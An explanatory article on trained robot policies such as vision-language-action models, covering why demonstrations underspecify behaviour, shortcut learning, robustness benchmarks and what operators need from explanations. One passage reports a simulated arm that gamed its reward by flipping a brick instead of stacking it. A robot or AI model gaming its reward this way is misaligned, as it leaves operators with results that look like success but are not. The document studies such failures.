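# What Operators Must Understand About Learned Robot Behaviour, and the Limits of Post Hoc Explanation

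## Learned robot policies, the people who run them, and kinds of explanation

A robot policy is the function that turns what a robot senses into what it does next. For decades engineers wrote these functions by hand. In a growing number of robots, the policy is now a neural network trained on data, and nobody has written down what the robot should do in each situation. The people who run these robots still need to know under which conditions a robot will act in a certain way, and what will happen when it does. Researchers have tried to help them with many kinds of explanation, including coloured maps over camera images, simplified sets of rules, and sentences in plain English, but it is unclear how much these explanations help operators.

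### Written and trained policies

Textbooks write a policy as a = π(o). The observation o is the sensor data at one moment, such as camera images, joint angles and the force on the gripper, and often includes a typed instruction. The action a is a movement command, such as a new position for the hand. Many policies instead return a probability for every possible action, π(a | o), and the robot picks one at random according to those probabilities, so the same scene can lead to different movements on different runs. *A Review of Communicating Robot Learning during Human-Robot Interaction* (Habibian, Alvarez Valdivia and colleagues, 2023) describes a policy as a mapping from states to actions. Strictly, a state is the whole situation, and an observation is the part of it that reaches the sensors. For example, a film of water on a cup is part of the state but may well be missing from the observation.

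Suppose an engineer writes a controller for an arm that carries cups. One rule might make the arm stop and sound the alarm if the gripper's force sensor reads less than two newtons while the hand is above the table. Anyone who can read code can find the condition and the action, and so can tell when the arm will stop. The rule may still be a bad one, and reading it won't show whether a wet cup will hold at two newtons.

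A trained network also takes in observations and outputs actions, but it contains no written rule such as "if the grip fails, stop the arm". It computes each action through a long chain of multiplications and additions, using fixed numbers called weights that training has set. *An Anatomy of Vision-Language-Action Models* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers robot models including one with a language model of two billion weights and others with seven billion. A trained network may well stop the arm every time the grip fails. If it does, the weights fix that behaviour as firmly as an engineer's rule would, but nobody can look up a line that states it.

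### Where learned behaviour comes from

In reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies a reward, a number that goes up when things go well, and the robot uses trial and error to find a policy that maximizes the total reward. A formula for the reward can be hard to write. Habibian and colleagues, for example, ask what the equations for safe driving would be. In some systems, people therefore score the robot's attempts or pick the better of two.

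In imitation learning, a person demonstrates a task by steering the arm through it, and training adjusts the network's weights until it returns roughly the action the person took for each recorded observation. The simplest version minimises the sum of (π(o) − a)² over all recorded pairs of observation o and action a, where π(o) is the network's output.

Other training data has no task attached. Engineers can train a network to predict what comes next in unlabelled recordings, such as videos or old robot logs with no record of what anyone in them was trying to do, and then build a policy on top of that network. They can also let a robot practise without a task, rewarding it for reaching situations that are new to it, and later choose from the movements it has learned.

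The vision-language-action model, or VLA, combines several of these. It is a large network that takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. Xu and colleagues divide it into three parts. The perception part turns images, words and joint readings into lists of numbers. The middle part, which they call the brain, combines these lists. In nearly all the leading models of 2025, it was a network already trained on images and text from the internet. The action part produces the motor commands. Some models divide the range of each movement into small bins and predict the next bin much as a language model predicts the next word. Others start with random numbers and refine them over several steps into a smooth stretch of motion. The network then learns from demonstrations on real robots how to apply its internet training to a particular set of motors.

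When a VLA lifts a cup by its handle, it may have learned to do so from the demonstrations, from pictures on the web, or from both. Neither source contains complete rules for how the robot should behave in each situation.

### The robots that run on them

By late 2026, VLAs control very different machines. Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2 controls systems from tabletop arms to full humanoids, according to The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes*. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) introduced its successor on 10 November, and the new model has already worked on car production lines in Hungary and Germany. There, Apptronik's Apollo 2 humanoids pick metal brackets out of loose bins in the order a Mercedes-Benz line needs them and put them into containers. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), gives the success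 rate as 96% and notes that the companies have not disclosed the number of trials.

The Warsaw firm Nomagic runs a VLA in the warehouses of paying customers. Its robots now need human help about half as often as before for problems they cause themselves (Constantin, 2026, *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots*). Homes are harder for robots. Humanoids from the Californian company Figure tidied living rooms, folded towels and made beds in 30 homes new to them. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model without the company's dataset of human behaviour (Salvador, 2026, *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*).

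These are good results for robots that nobody programmed for the particular bin or bed. But at a 96% success rate, a robot that attempted its job 500 times in a shift would still leave about 20 failures for somebody to sort out, and that person could not tell from the success rate which attempts would fail.

### The people around the robot

The operator is the person who sets up, supervises or stops a robot in use. In Nomagic's warehouses, this is whoever responds when an arm stalls. The developer trained the policy and can inspect and change both its weights and its training data. The user is the person the robot does the job for, and may never touch a control. A bystander has no part in the task but is within reach of the arm. An accident investigator arrives afterwards and has time to study the robot's recording, if it kept one. At home, one person is often both operator and user, and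 that person's child is a bystander.

An explanation that helps one of these people can be useless to another. Sakai and Nagai (2021), in *Explainable Autonomous Robots*, imagine a user who asks for a cold fizzy drink and sees the robot head for the pantry instead of the refrigerator. The user may ask what it is doing, how a drink from the pantry will end up cold, and why it is not going to the refrigerator. "Your younger brother drank it this morning" answers the last question for the user, but it would not help a developer who suspects a fault in the object recognition. Sakai and Nagai also think that most output of explainable AI, the research field that tries to show what a model's judgments are based on, helps experts debug a model but may mean nothing to anyone else.

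Operators fall somewhere between the two. They usually cannot retrain anything, and they often have to decide within a minute or so whether the robot should continue.

### A dropped cup

A robot arm in a canteen carries cups from a dishwasher to a shelf. It drops one and stops, and its screen displays "The cup slipped." What would the operator have to know to decide whether to restart the arm?

At least four different things could have happened.

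| What happened | Did the cup slip? | After a restart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The cup was wet | Yes | No trouble, once somebody dries the cups |
| The rubber on the gripper has worn smooth | Yes | More drops until somebody replaces it |
| The policy closes the gripper too little on glass, which no demonstration included | Yes | Plastic cups arrive, glasses break |
| The policy opened the gripper early, over a dark floor tile that resembles the shelf in the training images | No | Another drop whenever the arm passes that tile |

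"The cup slipped" is true in three of these cases, but it does not help the operator choose what to do in any of them, because the operator still does not know under what conditions the arm lets go of a cup. The choice also depends on the consequences of another drop. Dropping an empty plastic cup again wastes a few seconds, but a glass shattering next to a colleague's feet is a reason to leave the arm switched off until somebody has found the cause.

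The source of the sentence also matters. In the Mercedes-Benz pilot, one model keeps track of the work and a second moves the arms and hands. In a robot built this way, the model that writes about a drop may not be the one that controlled the fingers. The writing model might receive only a picture of an empty gripper and a cup on the floor, and write "slipped" in all four cases because people usually write that about dropped cups.

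### Kinds of explanation

"After the fact" can mean after training or after an event, and the two are easy to confuse. Researchers use "post hoc explanation" in the first sense, to mean an account of a trained policy's behaviour that is produced without changing the policy. A coloured map of the parts of the camera image that mattered most to the grasp is therefore post hoc even if the operator sees it a second before the gripper closes. The sentence about the slipped cup comes after both the training and the drop. A log of gripper forces that an investigator opens the next day also comes after the event, but it is a record that someone must interpret to explain what happened.

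The alternative to post hoc explanation is to design the policy so that people can read it, which Habibian and colleagues call a pre-hoc approach. In their example, a robot learns to open a door as a sequence of waypoints (reach for the door, turn the handle, pull), so a person can inspect each waypoint and spot the wrong one. Their post hoc examples leave the learning method unchanged and extract information from the learned policy. One technique identifies critical states, where the robot predicts that any departure from the policy would greatly reduce its reward. Another fills in a template to answer a question, as in "I inspect a part when that part is the wrong size or shape."

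The border between readable policies and post hoc explanations is not always sharp. An engineer can search for a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions, that behaves as much like a trained network as possible. If the engineer then runs the tree on the robot, the robot has a policy that people can read. If the network still controls the arm and the tree only describes it, the tree is a post hoc explanation and can be wrong about what the arm will do. A VLA with billions of weights is not readable by design, so any explanation of it has to be made afterwards.

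An explanation is faithful if it reflects the process that actually produced the action, and plausible if people find it convincing. It can be either one without the other. Sakai and Nagai give a medical example of an explanation that is faithful but implausible. If a program diagnoses influenza and gives joint pain as its reason, people accept the reason because it agrees with what they already believe. If it gives a scraped knee, people are not convinced, even if the scraped knee was the deciding factor in the diagnosis. In the case of the dark tile, the canteen's sentence would be entirely plausible but unfaithful, because it would not reflect what made the gripper open.

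For an operator, a believable but unfaithful explanation is the more dangerous kind, because the operator stops looking for the cause. People may also trust a robot's explanation too readily, since Sakai and Nagai list among common beliefs about robots that they do not lie and that their knowledge is always correct. Asking people whether an explanation satisfies them therefore measures only its plausibility. To find out whether it is faithful, someone has to intervene, for example by handing the arm a dry cup or covering the tile, and see whether the arm stops dropping cups.

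Finally, explanations differ in how much behaviour they cover. Some concern one action, such as this drop. Others try to describe the whole policy, as the engineer's rule covers every case where the force falls below two newtons. An account of the whole policy would come closest to what the canteen operator lacks, but even a perfect one has limits. Sakai and Nagai observe that making a policy transparent shows which action the system has learned to perform in which state. For a robot that learned from rewards, the only explanation of why it takes an action is then that the action should maximise its total reward.

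Most explanations that people meet in practice concern one action, but people can easily mistake them for general rules. In 2021 a group of researchers at Stanford University warned that explaining one behaviour of a large pretrained model need not show what the model will do with other inputs, even seemingly similar ones. They argued that nobody knew how far such a model works as a single mechanism and how far as a large collection of separate experts. If it works more like a collection, what holds for one task may not hold for the next. In the canteen, even a faithful account of why the arm dropped this glass would leave the operator guessing what it will do with the next one, which may be taller, or wet, or in different light.

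## Why the training data do not settle when a robot will act

Demonstrations show what a robot should do in the recorded situations. In every other situation the trained policy still returns an action, but the recordings alone do not determine which one. Many policies can match the same recordings equally well and then act differently when an object on the table moves. Researchers call this underspecification, and because of it even a developer with all the training data often cannot use the data to predict when the robot will reach, grip or let go.

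### The mug at the 40 cm mark

Suppose a person steers a robot arm to a mug 50 times, and the mug always stands at the 40 cm mark of a ruler along the table's edge. The recorded action is "move the hand to 40 cm" every time. One policy finds the mug in the camera image and moves the hand there, while another moves the hand to 40 cm whatever the image contains. Training minimises the squared error, which is zero for both policies.

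Now somebody moves the mug from the 40 cm mark to the 55 cm mark. The first policy sends the hand to 55 cm, but the second sends it to 40 cm, where it closes without gripping anything. The 50 recordings fit both policies equally well.

There are also infinitely many policies in between. If m is the position of the mug in the image and w is any number, then

π(o) = w·m + (1 − w)·40

has zero training error for every w, because m was always 40. With w = 0.5 and the mug at 55 cm, the hand goes to 47.5 cm and might knock the mug over.

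Another 5,000 demonstrations at the same mark would not determine w. A single demonstration at 45 cm would help, because it adds an error of 25(1 − w)², which is zero only if w = 1. But a policy that always goes to 40 cm would still have an average squared error of only about 0.5 square centimetres over all 51 recordings, so training that stops slightly short of the minimum error could leave that policy almost unchanged. Even w = 1 does not determine what the policy treats as the mug. If the mug was the only white object on the table, "go to the white object" fits the recordings equally well.

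In *LIBERO-PRO*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) told a trained model controlling a simulated robot arm to put a bottle of salad dressing in a basket, then removed the bottle. The arm still reached for where the bottle had stood and closed its gripper.

### Cues that demonstrations leave open

*Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), by Pim de Haan, Dinesh Jayaraman and Sergey Levine, is the best-known account of this problem in robotics. It gives the example of a car that learns to brake from recordings of a human driver. The camera also films the dashboard, where a lamp lights up whenever the driver brakes. The rule "brake if the lamp is on" predicts the recorded braking almost perfectly, but on the road the lamp comes on only after the car has started to brake, so a car that follows this rule may never brake for a pedestrian. If the dashboard is covered, the car has to learn from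 the view of the road instead. De Haan and his colleagues tested the idea in video games by adding the previous action to the image. Policies trained on these images still predicted the recorded actions well, but played worse than policies trained on the original images.

In a VLA, the picture often competes with the instruction. If every recorded scene goes with only one task, the picture already gives the task away. *APT* (2026) puts a number on this. Let H(ℓ|v) be the uncertainty about the instruction ℓ that remains once somebody has seen the picture v, and suppose it is at most ε. Then

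L_VLA ≤ L_VA ≤ L_VLA + ε,

where L_VLA is the lowest training loss that a policy with picture and instruction can reach, and L_VA is the lowest for a policy with the picture alone. If each kitchen counter in the data comes with a single instruction, ε is zero and the words are redundant. If two instructions are equally likely for each counter, the uncertainty is one bit, and a policy without the words can do noticeably worse. The bound does not determine which policy a training run will find. *APT* argues that training leans towards the picture-only policy because it is simpler, at least when the part of the network that produces movements starts from random weights.

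Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, found this behaviour on a real arm. They trained π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When they combined one task's instruction with the other task's camera position, the arm succeeded in only 20% of trials and often did the task that had been filmed from that position. They call this shortcut learning, meaning that the policy relies on something irrelevant that happened to go with the right action in training. A large training set does not by itself prevent it. Three policies trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of over a million robot recordings from many sources, were told to put a spoon on a towel. All three went for a Coke can instead, a task found only in a different part of the pool.

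A robot can also learn to associate a word with the wrong thing. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which the word "red" was paired with a downward movement during training. When the red object was at the top, the movement learned for "red" pointed away from it.

Demonstrations also leave open what their maker cared about. In Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026), in *Robots That Know What to Ask*, a person teaches a robot to carry coffee across a cluttered table and concentrates on keeping the cup upright. The distance to a nearby laptop varies from one demonstration to the next. Did the person not mind, or just not pay attention to it? In their model, the probability of a demonstrated path τ is

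P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ βᵢ θᵢ φᵢ(τ)).

Here φᵢ is a feature of the path, such as its distance from the laptop, θᵢ is how much the person cares about that feature, and βᵢ is how carefully the demonstrations reflect it. Only the product of βᵢ and θᵢ affects the probability. If βᵢ is close to zero, every value of θᵢ explains the recordings equally well, including the value for somebody who would be very upset about coffee on the laptop. Merker and colleagues therefore wrote a program to find features that vary a lot between demonstrations and ask the person for new demonstrations that address them. In a simulation and a study with a real arm, this recovered people's preferences better than random questions did. However, somebody must first have included "distance to the laptop" in the list of features.

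### Rewards, play and skills without names

A reward specifies a result but not how to achieve it. In 2017 Ivaylo Popov and colleagues at DeepMind trained a simulated arm to stack a red brick on a blue one. One version of the reward depended partly on the height of the red brick's underside. The arm raised the underside by flipping the brick over instead of stacking it.

Rewarding a robot only for success does not determine when it will act. In *Training Reasoning Models in Simulation to Natively Use Real Robots*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with image input to control robot arms. The reward was 1 if the simulator reported that the task was complete and 0 otherwise. It did not depend on how long the model reasoned before each movement, and in a few cases the model produced 32,000 tokens (pieces of words) before a single move, which takes over half a minute even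 on very fast hardware. During that time, a person standing beside the arm cannot tell by looking whether it is about to move or has stalled.

Recordings of play do not show what the person was trying to achieve. For *Learning Latent Plans from Play* (2019), Corey Lynch and colleagues had people steer a simulated robot without a set task, opening drawers and pushing blocks. A program then cut the recordings into short pieces and labelled each with the situation at its end, as if that had been the goal. From these pieces a network can learn π(a | o, g), the action that leads from observation o towards goal g. This saves effort because nobody has to describe what they were doing. But suppose a person opened a drawer and accidentally nudged a block to the left. The label then contains an open drawer and a block on the left, with no indication that only the drawer was intended. An operator who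 later gives the robot a picture of an open drawer cannot tell from the recordings whether it will also rearrange the blocks.

In unsupervised skill discovery, there is no demonstrator and no task. A well-known method is DIAYN, short for "Diversity Is All You Need", which Benjamin Eysenbach and colleagues published in 2018. Before each run, a program draws a number z, say from 1 to 10, and the policy π(a | s, z) acts on it for the whole run. Each number becomes a skill. Training maximises

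F = I(S; Z) + H(A | S) − I(A; Z | S),

where S stands for the states the robot visits, A for its actions and Z for the skill number.

- I(S; Z) measures how much a state reveals about the skill number. It is high if each skill takes the robot to places of its own.
- H(A | S) measures how varied the actions are in a given state, so it rewards trying many movements.
- I(A; Z | S) measures how much the action reveals about the number beyond what the state reveals. The minus sign means that skills have to differ in where they lead, and cannot merely differ in how the arm twitches on the way.

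The same expression equals H(Z) − H(Z | S) + H(A | S, Z). H(Z) is largest when all numbers are equally likely, so the program draws them with equal probability. To make H(Z | S) small, a second network guesses the number from the state, and the robot receives the reward log q(z | s) − log p(z). Here q(z | s) is the probability that the second network gives to the true number, and p(z) is the probability of drawing it. With ten skills, the reward is log 0.1 − log 0.1 = 0 when the second network guesses at chance level, and log 10, about 2.3, when it is certain and correct. Simulated bodies trained this way learned to run forwards and backwards and to do flips.

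No term in F depends on whether a skill is useful or safe. Skill 7 might sweep everything off the table, because an empty table is easy to tell from a full one. An engineer has to run the skill and watch it to find out what it does, and even then learns only what it did from the starting positions in those runs.

### How small errors carry a robot into unfamiliar situations

The policies in the mug example matched their recordings perfectly, but real policies make small errors that can compound. If the hand drifts a centimetre to the left, the next camera image differs slightly from all the recorded ones. The next action may then be a little worse, making the following image even less like the recordings.

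In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (2010), Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell calculated how much a learned policy's mistakes can add up. They assume a task of T steps, with a penalty between 0 and 1 at each step. In the situations that the demonstrator's own runs produce, the policy picks a wrong action with average probability ε. In the worst case, the robot never recovers from its first mistake and incurs the full penalty of 1 at every remaining step. The first mistake can happen at any of the T steps, with probability of about ε at each, and it affects at most T steps. The robot's expected total penalty therefore exceeds the demonstrator's by at most εT².

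With ε = 0.001 and 100 steps, the bound is 10. With 200 steps it is 40, so doubling the length of the task quadruples it. Many tasks stay far below this upper bound. If the robot returns to familiar situations within a few steps of each mistake, the extra error grows only in proportion to T.

Developers can reduce the errors by letting the policy act, asking the demonstrator for the right action in the situations the policy gets into, and adding these to the training data. Many VLAs also predict a stretch of movement at once, which leaves fewer decisions to get wrong. Liang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *CogACT2*, describe a model that predicts 30 actions at a time. But an arm that carries out the whole stretch is acting on an old picture.

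An operator who hears that a policy picks the right action 99.9% of the time should ask which situations that figure was measured in. If they came from the demonstrator's runs, the figure does not cover what happens after the robot's first mistake.

### What happens when somebody moves the objects

Most papers on VLAs report scores on LIBERO, a set of 40 simulated tasks with 50 demonstrations each. The test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except that the objects are shifted by amounts too small to notice by eye. A policy that stored one movement for each scene could therefore score close to 100%.

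Zhou and colleagues built LIBERO-PRO to find out how far that explains the high scores. They changed the objects' appearance or positions, the wording of the instruction, the task or the surroundings, and ran each task 50 times. OpenVLA (an openly available model), π0 and its successor π0.5 had all scored above 90% on standard LIBERO, but they nearly always failed when the objects were moved or the task was changed. The highest success rate they highlight for moved objects is 38%, for π0.5 on one of the four groups of tasks. When they replaced the instruction with "xxx", the arm still put the salad dressing in the basket. A robot that could put a bowl on the stove and could turn on the stove failed when asked to do one after the other.

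Smaller shifts can matter too. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) moved the basket five centimetres to the left, and the robot put the soup on the floor. They also looked for the cause in the models' internal activity.

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) produced 10,030 test tasks in *LIBERO-Plus* by making seven kinds of change. They moved the camera, started the arm in a different pose, rewrote the instruction, rearranged objects, and altered the lighting, the background and the sharpness of the image. The table gives success rates for four of these changes. The last row comes from Liang and colleagues.

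| Model | Standard LIBERO | Camera moved | Arm starts elsewhere | Instruction reworded | New background |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0 | 94.2 | 13.8 | 6.0 | 58.8 | 81.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, a retrained OpenVLA | 97.1 | 56.4 | 31.9 | 79.5 | 93.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT without wrist camera | 95.3 | 10.4 | 38.7 | 70.5 | 93.6 |
| CogACT2 (November 2026) | 99.4 | 91.1 | 93.0 | 95.5 | 99.4 |

When the main camera was moved, the second and third models differed by more than anyone could have predicted from the first column. The effects of combined changes are even harder to predict. When Fei and colleagues applied two changes at once, OpenVLA-OFT did worse than the separate results would predict, so testing each change alone can overestimate how well a model will perform.

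The fairly good scores for reworded instructions do not necessarily show that a model follows them. Fei and colleagues gave OpenVLA-OFT a blank instruction, and its success rate barely changed in one group of tasks. When they asked for the tomato sauce instead of the alphabet soup, it still tended to fetch the soup. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also reports high scores for OpenVLA-OFT, π0 and π0.5 without any instruction.

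How much the instruction matters seems to depend on whether the robot can infer the task from the scene. In tests by Grant and colleagues, removing the instruction lowered OpenVLA-OFT's success rate only from 99% to 96% in one group of tasks, but from 99% to 12% in another group, where all ten tasks share one scene. Fei and colleagues found a large drop only for long tasks, so the two sets of tests do not fully agree.

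By November 2026, the best models cope with most of the changes in LIBERO-Plus. LIBERO-PRO remains much harder, as these success rates show:

| Model and source | Standard LIBERO | Objects restyled | Instruction reworded | Objects moved | Different task |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| π0.5, in Tang and colleagues | 96.9 | 96.0 | 95.8 | 20.8 | 0.75 |
| π0.5, in Liang and colleagues | 96.9 | 85.4 | 95.5 | 28.2 | 25.3 |
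| CogACT2, in Liang and colleagues | 99.4 | 87.7 | 98.9 | 32.7 | 33.5 |
| Reasoning model, in Tang and colleagues | 74.4 | 60.2 | 73.3 | 57.5 | 57.4 |

The two rows for π0.5 differ widely across tasks. Tang and colleagues averaged results from the first version of the LIBERO-PRO paper instead of running π0.5 themselves. In both rows, π0.5 does well when the movement it learned still works and usually fails when the movement has to change. CogACT2 does better, but it still fails about two thirds of the time in the last two columns.

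The reasoning model starts from a much lower score but loses only about 17 points when objects move or the task changes. Tang and colleagues suggest that this smaller loss may come from reasoning about the task instead of imitating demonstrations. This is plausible, but the two models also differ in size and in the data they were trained on before they controlled a robot, so the comparison cannot isolate the cause. But on LIBERO-Plus, a different starting pose lowers the reasoning model's score by 36.5 points.

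### When broader data help

If the mug had stood in many places in the training data, the policy that always goes to 40 cm would have had a large training error. More varied data therefore help, but mainly with the conditions that vary in them. Fei and colleagues trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 additional recordings with varied conditions. Its overall success rate on LIBERO-Plus rose from 67.9% to 79.5%. The rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% when the camera was moved, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% when the starting pose was changed.

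Xing and colleagues give a formula for how strongly an irrelevant factor, such as the camera position, is linked to a relevant one, such as the task. It applies to two equally large sets of recordings that have no camera positions or tasks in common, and assumes that the two factors vary independently within each set. The strength of the link, on a scale from 0 to 1, is then 4/(C + 4), where C is the sum of four entropies in bits, one for the camera positions and one for the tasks in each set. With a single camera position and a single task per set, C is 0 and the link is 1, so the task can be identified from the camera position alone. With four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks in each set, each entropy is 2 bits, so C is 8 and the link falls to 1/3.

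Overlap between the sets weakens the link further. On their real arm, Xing and colleagues added recordings of a third object from both camera positions. Success on the swapped combinations rose from 20% to 75%, and the arm no longer did the task paired with the camera position. Artificial images of each scene from the other camera position raised success to 55%. But more variety can also make performance worse. In a simulation, they increased the number of camera positions from two to ten and gave each task its own positions. Success on new combinations fell to zero because every camera position now identified a task.

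Models trained on identical data can learn different shortcuts. In *When Listening Becomes Easier*, Gerigk, Aspuru-Takata and colleagues (2026) trained several VLAs on the same two simulated tasks, with one camera position per task, and then swapped the positions. π0 and π0.5 attempted the task paired with the camera position in training in 99% and 100% of cases. SmolVLA, a much smaller model, never did, but it completed the task it was told to do only 10% of the time, so a robot that avoids a shortcut may still fail for another reason.

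Other remedies leave the data unchanged. Gerigk and colleagues added a second network, trained to identify the task from the processed image, and trained the visual part of the VLA to make that difficult, so that the instruction became the more reliable cue. They tested this on a real robot with a variant of SmolVLA, using training data in which the colour of a cup and a towel in the background both matched the side where the cup belonged. When they swapped these cues, the robot followed them every time, but after training with the second network it followed the instruction every time. The method is not reliable for every model. With π0.5 in simulation, it worked in two of three training runs, and in the third the model still followed the camera cue in about 90% of cases. *Disentangling Spurious Correlations in Vision-Language-Action Models via Predicting Domain-Invariant Latent Lookahead*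 (2026) also changes what the network learns to represent.

Gerigk and colleagues trained the same variant of SmolVLA three times in simulation without the remedy. Its success rate with the familiar camera positions varied little between runs, with a standard deviation of 4 percentage points, but the share of swapped cases in which it followed the camera varied much more, with a standard deviation of 26 points. A supplier who retrains a robot on the same recordings could therefore deliver one that does the demonstrated tasks as well as before but responds to a different cue when something in the room changes.

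## What an operator needs to know before, during and after a task

An operator needs to understand a robot well enough to make accurate predictions about its behaviour that others can check. Suppose a canteen's operator switches on an arm on Monday morning that the supplier retrained over the weekend. Asked how many of the next 50 glasses the arm will break, the operator may have to guess, but by two o'clock everyone will know how good the guess was. If somebody asks only whether the operator understands the robot, the operator may say yes, and nobody can check the answer.

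### Questions with right and wrong answers

The table lists such questions for the canteen. The answers are invented, but each is specific enough to turn out wrong.

| When | Question | A possible answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before use | Where, and with which objects and people, does it work? | It shelves at least 98 of 100 dry plastic cups in daylight, with nobody within a metre |
| Before use | How does it fail? | It usually lets go too early and hardly ever hits anything |
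| During use | What will it do next? | It will carry this cup to the left end of the shelf |
| During use | Is it about to fail? | No, this grasp will hold |
| During use | Will a stop or a correction work, and how fast? | The hand stops within 10 cm of where it was when somebody pressed the button |
| Afterwards | Will it happen again? | Yes, with about one glass in 20 |
| Afterwards | Under what change would it not happen? | It won't drop glasses if somebody covers the dark tile |

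All of these are predictions or "what if" questions. "How does it fail?" counts as a prediction because the operator asks it to find out what the next failure will look like and who could get hurt. The operator can often settle the last question by experiment. If the arm drops one glass in 20 whether or not the tile is covered, it has about an 8% chance of handling 50 glasses without a drop, so 50 good runs with the tile covered are fairly strong evidence that the tile was the cause.

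A stop button and a spoken correction can work in very different ways. A button that directly brakes the motors bypasses the network, so an operator can use a ruler to measure how far the hand travels after the button is pressed. A spoken correction such as "Put it down" has to go through the policy, and several of the models tested on LIBERO carried on with the familiar task whatever the instruction was. Even a policy that follows instructions may respond slowly. If it plans 30 actions at a time and carries out ten per second, up to three seconds can pass before a correction has any effect, and a hand moving at half a metre per second covers 1.5 metres in that time.

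The table does not include the question "Why did it do that?" The answer is useful to an operator only if it changes the answer to one of the other questions. Suppose the four possible causes of the dropped cup (a wet cup, worn rubber, a weak grip on glass and the dark tile) are equally likely. Three of them would lead to more trouble even if somebody dried the cups, so the probability of more trouble after drying is 75%. A truthful "the cup slipped" rules out the tile and lowers the probability to 67%, which leaves the operator with a correct reason but almost as unsure as before. "The fingers opened over the dark tile while the grip was still firm" is much more useful, because it points to where the next drop will happen and to something the operator can change.

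### Situation awareness

Researchers who study how people work with machines faced a similar problem with pilots, who could lose track of what an aircraft was doing when automation did much of the flying. In 1988 Mica Endsley defined situation awareness by three levels, in which a person perceives the elements of a situation, comprehends what they mean, and projects what will happen to them in the near future. *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a review by the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine, uses the same definition. The canteen operator might see that the force sensor reads 1.5 newtons, realise that this is a weak grip for a glass, and expect the glass to fall before it reaches the shelf.

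Endsley also devised a test in which experimenters freeze a simulation at random moments, ask people what is happening and what will happen next, and compare the answers with the simulation's true state. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* describes a version with 100 people and replays of real drives in Las Vegas.

Chen, Procci and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory used the three levels of situation awareness to work out what a robot's display should show so that an operator can decide whether to step in (*Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency*, 2014). Sanneman and Shah applied the same levels to explanations of AI systems in general (*The Situation Awareness Framework for Explainable AI (SAFE-AI) and Human Factors Considerations*, 2022).

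| Level | What the person does (Endsley) | What the display shows (Chen and colleagues) | What the explanation covers (Sanneman and Shah) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Perceives the elements | The robot's state, goals and proposed actions | What the system did or is doing |
| 2 | Comprehends their meaning | Its reasoning and the constraints on its plans | Why it did so, given its goals |
| 3 | Projects what will happen | Predicted results, chance of success, uncertainty | What it will do next or in other circumstances, and what would change the result |

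Nearly all the operator's questions belong to level 3. In Endsley's model the levels build on each other, but Chen and colleagues treat them as separate kinds of information. They think an operator who is short of time may need only the proposed action and its likely outcome, not the reasoning. An operator who reads "lifting glass, 60% chance of reaching the shelf" can stop the arm without knowing what is wrong with the grip.

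A good display leads the operator to let the robot continue when it is right and to override it when it is wrong. Chen and colleagues don't expect a better display to make people trust a robot more, because people should trust an unreliable robot less. A display that only made people accept more of the robot's actions would not lead them to override its mistakes.

Sanneman and Shah separate "why" from prediction because knowing why a robot made one decision may not be enough to predict its next. An operator may want to predict what a change would do ("what if we switch to plastic cups?") or what change would produce a given result ("what would it take for the arm to stop dropping glasses?"). To work out what information a person needs, Sanneman and Shah recommend listing the person's goals, then the decisions each goal requires, and then the information each decision requires. An operator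 who only decides whether to press stop may need to know very little about the network.

*Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reports an experiment with a simulated robot that carried supplies for soldiers. Participants watched for threats while monitoring the robot on a display. They predicted the robot's future state better when the display included the robot's own projections than when it showed only the current situation, or only the current situation and the main reason for the robot's actions. Adding information about the robot's uncertainty did not improve their predictions further.

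This robot weighed explicit motives, such as saving time, and calculated how each action would affect its resources, so the display only had to show the results. A VLA may output only motor commands, so somebody has to build a separate forecast, which can be wrong even when it is displayed well.

*Self-Explainable Robots in Remote Environments* (Chiyah Garcia, Smith and colleagues, 2021) describes a wheeled inspection robot that learned from five demonstrations. Its network predicts the robot's path for the next five seconds, and a program works out which nearby objects influence that prediction. The program then writes messages such as "Turning left to avoid a barrel" to help a remote operator know when to step in. The team left the evaluation of these messages for later. Five seconds may be too short for an operator who is looking at another robot when the message appears.

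### Which explanation for whom

Two publications from the University of York match explanations to the people who need them. Both call explanations of a single decision local and those of the whole model global. Ward, in *Interpretability requirements*, recommends mostly global explanations for developers, who have to predict and correct bad behaviour, and local ones for end users and for accident investigations. McDermid, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *Artificial intelligence explainability*, make finer distinctions:

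| Person | When they need the explanation | Kind |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator | Before approval | Global |
| Company that puts the system into service | Before use | Global |
| End user, such as a car driver | At the time of the decision | Local |
| Expert user, such as a remote pilot | At the time of the decision | Local and global |
| Person affected by a decision, such as a patient | At the time of the decision | Local |
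| Accident investigator | After the accident | Local and global |

A robot operator fits neither user group perfectly. Someone who supervises warehouse arms from another building is close to a remote pilot, while someone with a humanoid in the living room is closer to a driver. Both need to know in which situations the robot works, and a local explanation does not answer that. Ward's advice for end users would therefore leave the first question in the list unanswered. The table by McDermid and colleagues has a similar gap, because it gives neither user group anything before use.

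McDermid and colleagues based their scheme on their experience with developers, industry and regulators, and they call for studies to check it. They also doubt that explanations during a drive would be useful to drivers in practice, although their own table recommends giving them "at the time of the decision". For self-driving cars, they suggest it may be reasonable to choose a more powerful model whose decisions investigators can still analyse after an incident.

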